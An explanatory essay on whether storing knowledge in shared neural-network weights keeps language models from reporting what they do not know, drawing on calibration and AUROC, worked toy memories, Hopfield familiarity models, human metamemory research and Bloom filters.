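# Does learning that gives AI models broad knowledge limit their ability to report what they do not know?

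## What does the claim say, and what counts as reporting ignorance?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject. They also give false answers, just as fluently, when they should say "I don't know." Some researchers attribute both behaviors to the way a model stores what it has learned, in one shared set of numbers with no separate record for each fact. On this view, the sharing lets the model answer so widely but also prevents it from detecting where its knowledge ends. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes the general claim that false answers "follow from the principles that enable such systems to generalize at all."

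In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers set the function's adjustable numbers, called weights, in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights until the network predicts a huge collection of text well, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant using example dialogues, human ratings or automatic rewards. Nobody enters facts one at a time at either stage.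 *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes the result as a model that "predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts."

This kind of storage is usually called distributed representation. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted it with the simpler scheme of giving each entity its own unit in the network. In a distributed scheme, each entity is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. The weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, are also shared. Each one helps to store many patterns, so a given memory has no single location. In a database, by contrast, a search for Kalai's birthday returns an empty result if there is no row for it. The argument from shared weights depends on whether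 anything in a network serves the same function as that empty result.

### Three readings of "inherently limits"

The claim can mean that no model with broad knowledge can report what it does not know, that such a model can do so only by giving up something else, or that it usually fails to do so with current training methods. Evidence against one of these may not count against the others.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, defend the strongest form of the impossibility reading. They argue that a low probability inside a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, shows only that similar text was rare in training. They also argue that when the model writes "I don't know", it is reproducing a phrase that suits the context, and that the phrase "has no internal correlate." To support this, they tested a program they call the Licensing Oracle,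 which checks each answer against an outside store of facts and blocks whatever it cannot confirm. It let through no false answers to questions about philosophers and about American rivers. This is good evidence that an outside check is sufficient. The impossibility reading makes the much stronger claim that nothing inside the network could do even part of the same job, and the experiment did not test that.

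A single network with broad knowledge would refute the impossibility reading if, clearly more often than chance, the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong. This would have to hold even for questions unlike those it learned to decline. (If reporting ignorance meant never making a mistake, the impossibility reading would be close to trivial, since hardly any person meets that standard either.) A program that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't a relevant counterexample because it has no broad knowledge. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and declines everything else. It proves, as they intended, that hallucination is not inevitable for language models as such. But the database keeps each fact in its own record, so the program isn't evidence about broad knowledge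 held in shared weights.

One reading of the claim is that a network can report its gaps, but only if it uses more memory, trains on more data or gives fewer correct answers. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) approaches the memory version through a theorem on membership testing, the task of deciding whether a given item belongs to a stored set. The data version concerns facts that the training text mentions too rarely for a network to learn them reliably. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out that a model that stays silent whenever it is in doubt also withholds many answers that would have been right, a loss they call a "utility tax".

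On one reading, the claim is that a model must give up some correct answers to report what it does not know. A network that flags its gaps would refute this if it got as many questions right as a network of the same size, trained on the same text, that always answers. Proof that no method can avoid some minimum loss of correct answers would justify the word "inherently", but a loss that shrinks with each improvement in method would not.

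On the tendency reading, models fail to report ignorance because of how developers train and grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe hallucination as "an unintended outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives" and deny that it is an inherent deficiency. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) makes a similar argument about self-description in general. It says that deployed models lack self-knowledge but may still be able to acquire it, since nothing in their training selects for it.

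Two findings would count against the tendency reading. The first is that ordinary assistants admit most of the gaps in their knowledge, which would leave no tendency to explain. The second is that models still cannot identify which questions to skip after developers heavily reward abstention, which would mean that training was not the obstacle. If only the tendency reading turns out to be true, the original claim is false in any ordinary sense of "inherently".

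In practice, it is hard to tell whether honest reports of ignorance require giving up correct answers or whether training just tends not to produce them. A developer who could get honest reports by giving up some correct answers may choose not to, and Yona and colleagues think this choice is common. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to keep the network and its data fixed and change only what the training rewards.

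### Calibration, discrimination and the 60-in-100 model

Coverage here means the share of questions in a domain that a model answers correctly, though researchers who study abstention often use the word for the share a model attempts, right or wrong. A hallucination is a false statement given as if it were known, and abstention is declining to answer. A wrong guess that the model clearly marks as a guess is therefore an error but not a hallucination, a distinction Yona and colleagues also make. Models with similar coverage can hallucinate at very different rates. In an OpenAI comparison on short factual questions, two models had coverage of 22% and 24% but wrong-answer rates of 26% and 75%, almost entirely because the first model abstained more often.

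Calibration and discrimination are two easily confused properties of a model's confidence. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

Suppose that a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100, answers all 100, and states 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 60% of the answers it gave with 60% confidence are right. But its stated confidence doesn't show which 40 answers it doesn't know. A user has to check all 100 answers to find the wrong ones, and a rule that tells the model to abstain below some level of confidence will make it abstain on every question or on none.

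A second model might also get 60 right, but state 90% confidence on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. It too is perfectly calibrated. If it abstains on the questions where its confidence is 30%, it avoids 35 of its 40 errors but gives up 15 correct answers.

The standard measure of this difference is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. As a cut-off moves down the confidence scale, the curve plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is the definition used in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026). Ties count as one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what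 random confidence would give.

The model that always states 60% has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. The second model gives the right answer higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs and the same confidence in 750 (45 × 5 among the confident answers and 15 × 35 among the doubtful ones). Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

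A model can also have the opposite problem, with perfect discrimination but bad calibration. One that states 99% confidence on its 60 right answers and 95% on its 40 wrong ones is badly calibrated but has an AUROC of 1. This is easy to fix, because anyone with a sample of marked answers can work out that 95% from this model means "wrong". Grimbly (2026) notes in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that rescaling confidence scores without changing their order does not change the AUROC. Developers can therefore fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but this cannot add the discrimination a model needs to say which answers it does not know.

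Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that errs on 25% of questions. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Another distribution of confidence with the same AUROC would give somewhat different losses.

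AUROC also depends on which questions go into the test. Grimbly tested seven models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages, and found an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. When he kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English fell to the level in the African languages, the gap almost disappeared. A low AUROC may therefore reflect hard questions as much as poor self-knowledge, so comparing AUROC between tests is risky.

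### Signal and report

A model can state its confidence as a number, but it may also carry information about its own knowledge that never reaches the user. An internal signal is information about whether the model knows the answer, found in its activations (the values its units take while it processes a question) or in its output probabilities. A report is what the model tells the user.

The birthday example contains both a report from the model and a separate sign of its ignorance. DeepSeek-V3 was told to reply only if it knew, and all three times it gave a date with no caveat. But the three dates differed. A model that had stored the birthday would have tended to repeat it, so the disagreement was a sign of ignorance that anyone could find by asking more than once. Yona and colleagues similarly distinguish between a model's intrinsic uncertainty, which is high when repeated attempts would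 produce conflicting answers, and its linguistic uncertainty, which is the doubt it expresses.

Kalai and colleagues used this kind of variation between answers to report ignorance. They had a model answer each question twice, asked the same model whether the two answers agreed, and recorded an abstention if they did not. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but it also reduced right answers from 71% to 61%.

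Signal and report can also differ when the report is accurate. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite experiments in which researchers told a model that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time. When asked for the probability, the model stated it correctly, but it generated its own coin flips from different probabilities. A model's stated probability is thus weak evidence of its output probabilities, and researchers need to measure the two separately. Ackermann and Emanuilov deny that there is any signal of ignorance to report, whereas someone who holds the tendency reading expects to find one that training has left unused.

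It is also unclear whether a hedge counts as reporting ignorance if it doesn't depend on what the model itself knows. A model might learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. Because models know less about obscure people, its hedges would distinguish quite well between questions it can and can't answer, and users would benefit. But the same rule would work equally well for any other model, so the hedges would provide no information specific to this one. *Strangers to Themselves* documents the general problem that a model can describe itself fairly accurately by describing a typical model, because rates of agreement with test items are strongly correlated across models. A stricter test uses questions on which two models' knowledge differs and checks whether their reports differ accordingly.

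A model could pass that test without introspection in any rich sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the mechanism for recognizing a familiar name appeared to be separate from the mechanisms for retrieving facts about the person. Such a familiarity check would be an internal signal, so a report of ignorance based on it would pass the test.

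Finally, a model can be wrong without having a gap to report. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, contrast two errors. Asked where Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, was born, a model may answer "Portland" even though it has learned nothing that supports that answer. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Chicago" because its training text strongly links him to that city. The second error is a false belief, in the limited sense that the weights support the wrong answer about as firmly as they support right ones.

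The researchers sorted real errors into these classes by blocking the flow of information from the name in the question and measuring how far the model's output probabilities moved. An error counted as a learned association if the probabilities moved more than they did for the average correct answer. In LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta, 1,406 of 8,787 errors fell into this class. Existing detection methods separated the unsupported guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For the learned associations, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69, no better than chance at the low end. After being trained to refuse, the model did so for 82% of the guesses and 33% of the associations. The cut-off between the classes is a convention, and a different one would change the counts, but probably not a difference in detection this large.

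Yona and colleagues call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. It seems wrong to count them as failures to report ignorance, since every fallible person would also fail by that standard. They are still a serious problem for users because they are more common on familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues found that learned associations accounted for 1% of answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 14% of answers about the most-viewed.

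## Does storing facts in shared weights leave any trace of what is missing?

A neural network produces an output for any input. It multiplies the numbers that encode the input by its weights and passes the results from layer to layer. Because no step looks up a record, the network has no built-in equivalent of the empty result a database returns when a record is missing.

Those who think that broad knowledge limits self-knowledge add that the same property lets a network answer questions nobody taught it. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and training changes the weights that act on the pattern for chimpanzees. Because the pattern for gorillas is similar, the same changes also raise the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. A distributed network makes this guess automatically, whereas a system with one unit per animal would need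 an extra process. But the network has no label to separate its guess about gorillas from what it was taught about chimpanzees.

According to Hinton and colleagues, a network recalls something by building the pattern that best fits the cue. That pattern is a genuine memory if training on that item made it stable, and a confabulation if it became stable through the combined effect of training on several other items. They wrote that a confabulation "may be indistinguishable from the real thing" to the person remembering.

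A memory small enough to work through by hand shows that a network can have a measurable property that distinguishes stored facts from missing ones. If no such property existed, a model would be unable to report what it does not know.

### A memory with eight weights

A memory with four input units and two output units, and so eight weights, has to store two facts. The cue a = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 should produce the answer u = (0.6, 0.8), and the cue b = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 should produce the answer v = (0.8, −0.6). Each of these lists has length 1, meaning the squares of its entries add up to 1. The overlap of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The cues have an overlap of zero, so they are orthogonal (at right angles), and so are the answers.

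To store a fact, multiply each entry of its answer by each entry of its cue. Adding the results for both facts gives these weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Output 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Every weight contains a part of both facts. The 0.7 in the top left corner, for example, is 0.3 from the first fact plus 0.4 from the second. Recall is still perfect. The cue a produces (0.6, 0.8), and b produces (0.8, −0.6). For any other cue, the memory returns a mixture of the stored answers, each weighted by the overlap between its cue and the new one.

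The new cue (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 has an overlap of ½ with both a and b, so the output is (0.7, 0.1), an even blend of the two stored answers. The output's direction alone doesn't reveal that it is a blend, but its length is √(0.49 + 0.01), or about 0.71, while a stored answer has length 1. The cue (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 has no overlap with either stored cue, and the output is (0, 0), which is the closest a distributed memory comes to a database's empty result. The length of the output, or match strength, therefore carries information about how new the cue is, even though all eight weights serve both facts.

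A later step can erase that information by rescaling every output to length 1. The blend then becomes (0.99, 0.14), which is as long as a real memory. Rescaling cannot change an output of exactly zero, but a little noise might turn (0, 0) into (0.01, 0), which rescaling would turn into (1, 0). That output is pure noise, yet it is also as long as a real memory. In this example, the loss comes from the rescaling rather than the shared storage.

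Language models contain rescaling steps like this, called normalization layers. A model's last step also turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so it always produces some word. Neither step necessarily erases evidence of a weak match, because the network can also encode that evidence in the direction of its activations or in probabilities spread evenly over many words. How much of it survives in real language models has to be measured.

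Match strength also becomes a weaker signal of what is missing as a memory stores more relative to its size. Four input units have room for only four mutually orthogonal cues. If a memory stored four such cues with four orthogonal answers, every possible cue of length 1 would produce an output of length 1, so the length would not show whether a cue had been stored. The signal disappears completely only when the stored cues cover the input space perfectly evenly. With randomly chosen cues, it fades gradually as the memory fills.

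### The argument from missing records

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, whose value was near 1 for "true" and near 0 for "false". They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Adding that fact to a database would add one row, but the two networks had different weights throughout, and no particular difference corresponded to the fact about eggs. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense of separate states that a person can gain or lose one at a time.

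The networks were built for an argument about common-sense psychology, but they also illustrate how a network's answers can hide what was missing from its training. The first network correctly classed "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither statement was in its training set. A user who saw only these answers could not tell that the network was extrapolating.

The network could still have contained some sign of what was missing. Its output is a number, and a value around 0.5 would be neither "true" nor "false". Even without a separate state for each fact, a network could give outputs closer to 0.5, on average, for statements outside its training. Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that networks like theirs might store each statement separately in some undiscovered way, and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument. They left it to critics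 to show that such storage was likely.

Another reply is that the records are missing but little follows from this. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares the argument to a bad inference from physics: quantum theory does not vindicate the ordinary idea of a table, but that does not imply that there are no tables. The same reasoning applies to ignorance. Even if a network has no separate record of a birthday, there can still be a fact about whether it has learned the birthday, which shows in whether it reliably gives the right date when the question is worded differently.

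A more cautious argument is based on the distinction Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993) drew in *The Cognizer's Innards* between knowledge that is in a system and knowledge that is available to it. Abrahamsen (1993), in a commentary on their paper, *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, describes the unavailable type as "trapped inside procedures". A simple network can use what it has learned only by performing the task it learned.

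The evidence for the distinction came from children. In Abrahamsen's illustration, a young child can draw a person fluently, but only by running through the whole routine from start to finish. When she is older and an experimenter asks for "a man that does not exist", she can leave out a leg, and later still she can swap an arm and a leg. Karmiloff-Smith explained this by proposing that children go on to redescribe their own procedures in a form that other mental processes can use. In *Learning & Labeling*, Dennett (1993) quotes the paper's description of such a mind as one that "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented". Abrahamsen was less sure that children needed new representations, and thought that new processes acting on old representations might explain the same drawings.

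On either account, a network trained only to produce answers would by default have no access to its own gaps. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith did not think this limit was permanent, and they looked for ways to extend such networks. One was to keep the trained network and also make a pruned copy that other processes could use more easily. Their argument supports the claim that developers have to add something to give a network this access, but it gives no reason to think that they can't.

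The best-known recent version of the argument is about language models. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that these models "don't have a database of records like any proper business would". His example was an AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer. It correctly mentioned Shearer's voices for *The Simpsons* and his role as the bass player in *This Is Spinal Tap*, but it called him British, though he was born and raised in Los Angeles, and named the bass player David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. According to Marcus, the model got Shearer's nationality wrong because he belongs to groups, such as comedians and musicians, that include many British people, and words for those groups often occur near the word "British".

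This account is plausible and matches the blend in the eight-weight memory, where a cue that partly resembles several stored ones gets a mixture of their answers. Marcus also concludes that language models understand their own output too superficially to begin checking it. The biography is weak evidence for that, because it shows what the system wrote but doesn't show whether the model gave "David Stanhill" a lower probability than the true statements around it. In the eight-weight memory, the blend was detectable until something rescaled it.

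### Interference between overlapping features

Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* how blends arise in trained networks. They built very small networks that had to represent more features (properties of the input, such as "is British") than the networks had units. When the features rarely occurred together, each one got its own direction in activation space during training, but the directions overlapped, an arrangement called superposition. In one solution, two units represented five features, with directions spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

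This arrangement can make an absent feature look present. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.31. If only feature 1 is present, its reading is 1, and the reading for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.31. A threshold can remove that false signal. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, the reading for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The readings for features 1 and 3 are only 0.19 each, because their directions are 144 degrees apart and partly cancel. The absent feature then has a higher reading than either of the features that are present.

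Superposition works well on average only because such coincidences are rare. When they occur, the network detects a feature that isn't present, and the match isn't weak enough to reveal the error. This interference comes from a shortage of units. With five units instead of two, the five features could have orthogonal directions and would not interfere.

Another source of interference is the overlap between items' patterns, which a network needs in order to generalize, however many units it has. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that giving every item an orthogonal pattern prevents interference but also ends automatic generalization. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas had no overlap, nothing learned about one would carry over to the other. This need for overlap is the strongest argument for the claim that broad knowledge and blurred boundaries have a common cause. Neuroscientists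 have worked out how much this overlap harms the detection of gaps in some simple networks.

### Familiarity as a network's energy

People sometimes recognize someone they cannot place. Psychologists call this sense of recognition familiarity and distinguish it from recollection, which brings back the name or the earlier meeting. In models of the two processes, a network can detect that a pattern is new long after it has stored too much to recall anything.

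The standard model of recall is the Hopfield network. It has N units, each in state +1 or −1, and every unit has a connection to every other. To store P patterns, the designer sets the weight between units i and j to

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ,

where ξᵢ is the state of unit i in a stored pattern and the sum runs over all P patterns. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a cue and updates its units one by one until nothing changes, ideally at the stored pattern that the cue most resembles. Physicists describe this process with a quantity called energy,

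E(x) = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ,

which is low when the activity x agrees with the weights. Cortes, Greve and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory*, express the energy as a sum of squared overlaps between the current activity and the stored patterns, with a minus sign and a scale factor. In the eight-weight memory, the squared length of the output is also a sum of squared overlaps (¼ + ¼ = ½ for the blended cue). Energy is thus the same measure of match strength in a larger network.

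Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier (2001), in *Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, calculated how well energy separates old patterns from new ones. On average, 2E is −N for a stored pattern and 0 for a random new one. Chance overlaps with the other stored patterns add noise to both, with a standard deviation of √(2P). Calling a pattern familiar when 2E is below the halfway point, −N/2, gives errors in no more than 1% of cases as long as P stays below about 0.023N². Recall in the same network breaks down at about 0.145N patterns. With 1,000 units, the limits are about 145 patterns for recall and 23,000 for familiarity.

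The square appears because the gap between old and new patterns grows in proportion to N while the noise grows only as the square root of P. P can therefore grow as fast as N² before the noise catches up. Bogacz and Brown (2002), in *The restricted influence of sparseness of coding*, give a more intuitive reason. Deciding whether a pattern is familiar requires one bit of information, whereas recall has to restore the state of every unit. A network with N units has about N² weights, so if each pattern takes up N bits, there is room for a number of patterns proportional to N, and if each takes up one bit, for a number proportional to N². (Cortes and colleagues put the familiarity limit much higher, at N²/2, but only because they accept a separation of one standard deviation between old and new, which would mean errors in about 31% of cases.)

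Storage in this network is as distributed as it can be, since every weight helps store every pattern. Yet recognizing that a pattern is missing is far easier than recalling a stored one, which is the opposite of what the impossibility reading predicts.

Bogacz and colleagues acknowledge that an "external agency" calculates the energy and that the Hopfield network itself does not use it. They therefore designed a second network that computes a similar quantity with its own units. One layer of neurons responds according to how well the input matches its weights, and a decision neuron becomes active when most of the neurons that could respond do so. This network can handle about 0.012N² patterns, half as many as the energy calculation allows, but it cannot recall anything.

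The difference in energy between old and new patterns also fades quickly in a network that does recall. In simulations by Cortes and colleagues, the two energies became similar after about four or five rounds of updates. By then the network has moved from the cue toward a stable state, and the stable states it reaches from new cues have low energy too. As with the rescaled output, producing a definite answer removes the evidence that the cue was unfamiliar, so the energy has to be measured before the network settles.

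### What similar and recombined inputs do to the signal

These capacities apply to random patterns with nothing in common, but real experiences often share features, as pictures of faces or sentences about actors do. In *Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, Bogacz and Brown (2003) measured the effect of such correlations on several types of network. Most of them used Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. In a Hebbian network with 200 neurons, an average correlation of only 0.04 between inputs reduced capacity to less than a fifth of its value for unrelated patterns. The reduction was greater in larger networks.

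Two other networks had to use the same weights to learn the common features of their inputs and to detect familiarity. Their capacity fell to less than a sixth. Bogacz and Brown explain that features found in many inputs come to dominate the weights and obscure what is particular to each input. Learning common features also lets a network generalize, so this is evidence that broad learning can weaken the detection of gaps.

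But the result depended on the learning rule. An anti-Hebbian network, whose storage is just as distributed, weakens the connections from active inputs to the neurons that respond to them, so repeated features stop having much effect and the unusual parts of each pattern stand out. At the same correlation of 0.04, it kept almost 90% of its capacity. Bogacz and Brown calculated that, in a network of the size they estimated for the human brain region involved and with correlations close to those recorded in monkeys, the anti-Hebbian rule could recognize 1,000 to 10,000 times as many patterns as the Hebbian one. They took this as an argument for a specialized familiarity network alongside the ones that learn features. Their conclusion covers the combined models published at the time, which had a single layer of learning neurons, and does not prove that one network could never do both jobs well.

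Better learning rules do not remove another weakness, which is that a question can be familiar even when its answer is not stored. In the linear memory, suppose half of each cue encodes a person and the other half encodes what the question asks, such as a birthplace or a birthday. The memory holds four facts about a famous actor and the birthdays of 12 other people, but not the actor's birthday. The cue for the missing birthday has an overlap of ½ with each of those 16 stored cues, so if all the answers are orthogonal, the output has length √(16 × ¼) = 2. Suppose the memory also holds one fact about an obscure person, of a type it holds for nobody else. The cue for that fact overlaps only with itself, so the output has length 1, a match half as strong as the one for the missing birthday.

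The same thing can happen in a familiarity network. Bogacz and colleagues generated a random 50-bit pattern, then stored 15 other patterns that each shared 10 bits with it. The network classed the original pattern as familiar in 62.4% of 1,000 trials, although it had never been stored. A signal that detects wholly new inputs can therefore fail on new combinations of familiar parts, and many questions people ask language models are such combinations.

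### A second network that bets on the first

Judging whether an answer is right requires a signal about the answer as well as the question. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) tried to produce such a signal by training a second network to bet on whether the first network's answers were right. They started from the distinction between knowledge in a system and knowledge for the system. They argued that a network that has learned to predict sequences contains a rich representation of how those sequences work, but can use it only to make predictions.

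In their main design, the first network receives a pattern and has to reproduce it. A set of comparison units computes the difference between each input and its corresponding output. The second network takes these differences and activates one of two units, one for a high bet and the other for a low bet. During training, the researchers rewarded high bets on right answers and low bets on wrong ones.

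They wanted to match experiments in which people bet on their own decisions. One participant, GY, has blindsight, which means he can locate objects in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. With faint stimuli he chose the right location 74% of the time, but he bet high on only 16% of his right answers and 23% of his wrong ones, so his bets were not a useful guide to whether he was right. With clear stimuli he bet high on 80% of his right answers and 20% of his wrong ones. GY's brain evidently had information about the faint stimuli that his bets did not reflect, so people too can have an internal signal without a matching report.

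The researchers simulated this experiment, adding noise to make the stimuli faint. They also simulated an experiment in which people learn the rules behind strings of letters without realizing it. The figures below come from their results, with the AUROC calculated from the bets.

| Simulation | Right answers | High bets on right answers | High bets on wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
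| Faint stimuli | 78.5% | 37% | 9% | 0.64 |
| Clear stimuli | 80% | 63% | 23% | 0.70 |
| Letter strings, short training | 72% | 51% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Letter strings, long training | 98% | 65% | 25% | 0.70 |

Pasquali and colleagues described the bets on faint stimuli as no better than chance, because only 48.5% of them were high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. But that measure counts a cautious low bet on a right answer as an error, and a network that always bet high would have scored 78.5% without any information about which answers were right. Measured by AUROC, the bets distinguished right from wrong answers somewhat, but not very well, in every condition, and the last figure comes from a condition in which only 2% of answers were wrong.

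The letter-string simulation is the more interesting of the two. The second network learned to bet on random patterns while monitoring a partly trained first network. The researchers then froze the second network's weights, reset the first network, and trained the first on letter strings. The second network's bets were still informative, though it had never bet on letter strings before, so it had learned something general about what the first network's errors look like. A model that can report its ignorance needs this kind of generalization, because it has to do so on questions unlike those it practiced on, but the simulation shows it only on a tiny scale.

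The first network's task was to copy its input, so the comparison units could check its output against the correct answer. They could not do this for a question about someone's birthday, because the input does not contain the date. The network could check how well it reproduces the question, but that would again measure only familiarity.

The third simulation avoided this problem. The first network chose between four decks of cards, and the second read its hidden units directly and learned from wins and losses when to bet high. When the second network learned slowly, its bets lagged behind the first network's improving choices, and when it learned fast, they kept up. Pasquali and colleagues consider this version less impressive because its skill is tied to one task and, in their view, the knowledge is in the system but not available to it. A bet that tracks the right answers is still enough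 to warn a user, whatever it implies about awareness, but learning to bet this way requires someone to supply feedback on which answers were right.

### What people do

Human memory is probably distributed as well. Hinton and colleagues thought the best psychological evidence for distributed representations was how closely their strengths and weaknesses match those of the human mind. Yet people can easily say "I don't know", often without searching their memory for long.

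Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981), in *Decisions About Ignorance*, timed how long people took to say that they didn't know something. People answered quickly when they had nothing relevant in memory, and more slowly when they knew related facts that didn't settle the question. The researchers proposed that people first check whether they have any relevant information, and examine it in detail only if they do. In some experiments, they explicitly taught people that a certain fact was unknown. People then answered "don't know" more slowly than when they had learned nothing on the subject. So people can evidently recognize that they don't know a fact without having stored that it is unknown.

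The quick check resembles the familiarity signal in the network models, and the brain seems able to perform it. Bogacz and Brown review recordings from a monkey's perirhinal cortex, a region in the temporal lobe, where about a quarter of the neurons responded strongly to new objects but only weakly or briefly when the objects appeared again. The difference emerged within a tenth of a second. Bogacz and Brown also cite a 1973 experiment in which Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures once each. When he later paired old pictures with new ones, people picked out the old ones with 83% accuracy on average.

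People can also judge whether they know something they cannot recall at the moment. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the Feeling-of-Knowing Experience*, asked people general-knowledge questions and, when they could not answer one, asked whether they felt they would recognize the answer. On a later multiple-choice test, they did better on the questions where they had that feeling. Their judgments were far from perfect, but they carried information about what was in memory that people had failed to recall.

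In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Reder and Ritter made people decide very quickly whether to remember the answer to an arithmetic problem or calculate it. People who had often seen the numbers in a problem tended to choose memory, even when the problem combined those numbers in a new way and they had never learned its answer. The linear memory makes the same mistake about the famous actor's birthday. Similarly, people who hear a list of words such as "sugar", "sour" and "chocolate" commonly remember hearing "sweet", which was not on the list. Bogacz and colleagues designed their test with overlapping 50-bit patterns to imitate that experiment.

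Confabulation in the medical sense is an extreme case. Some patients, often after damage to the frontal lobes, give detailed false accounts of their own past and believe them. Distributed storage alone doesn't make people unable to detect gaps, or everyone would confabulate all the time. Confabulation becomes severe after particular injuries, which suggests that healthy brains check what memory produces, and that this checking can fail while storage and recall continue.

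So the impossibility reading is false as a claim about distributed storage in general, since even the eight-weight memory contains a trace of what is missing, and people use such traces every day. The argument from missing records does show that a network doesn't automatically return an empty result. Some part of the system has to read a graded signal before later processing erases it, and developers or evolution have to provide that part. This fits the tendency reading, since training that never rewards the use of the signal may leave it unused. It also remains possible that honest reports reduce memory capacity or the number of correct answers, because overlap between items weakens the signal and a network of limited size cannot avoid overlap. But the anti-Hebbian networks show that this loss can differ a thousandfold between learning rules applied to equally distributed storage, so its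 size in any one network is poor evidence of a limit on all of them.

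## How much memory does it take to tell known facts from unknown ones?

Better learning rules let a network detect gaps in its knowledge with less memory, but no rule can go below a minimum established by research on membership testing. In *Exact and Approximate Membership Testers*, Carter and colleagues (1978) asked how much memory it takes to tell whether an item is in a stored set. An exact tester makes no mistakes, while an approximate tester accepts every stored item and also a small fraction of the items outside the set. These false positives are the simplest formal counterpart of hallucination, because the tester treats something it never stored as known.

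The approximate version applies here because a language model is much smaller than its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose 8 billion weights take up about 32 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about 7,000. Some researchers therefore describe a model as a lossy compression of its training text, like an image file that drops fine detail to save space. This explains why some facts go missing, but not why a model fills the gaps with confident false statements instead of leaving them blank.

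### The Bloom filter

The best-known approximate tester is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970. Some early Unix spell-checkers kept their dictionary in one (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004, *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*). This saved memory, but a misspelling occasionally got through.

The filter starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To store a word, the program applies several hash functions, which are fixed rules that each turn a word into a seemingly random position in the row. It then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a word, it computes the positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the word is certainly not in the set, because storing it would have set that bit to 1. If all are 1, the program treats the word as part of the set.

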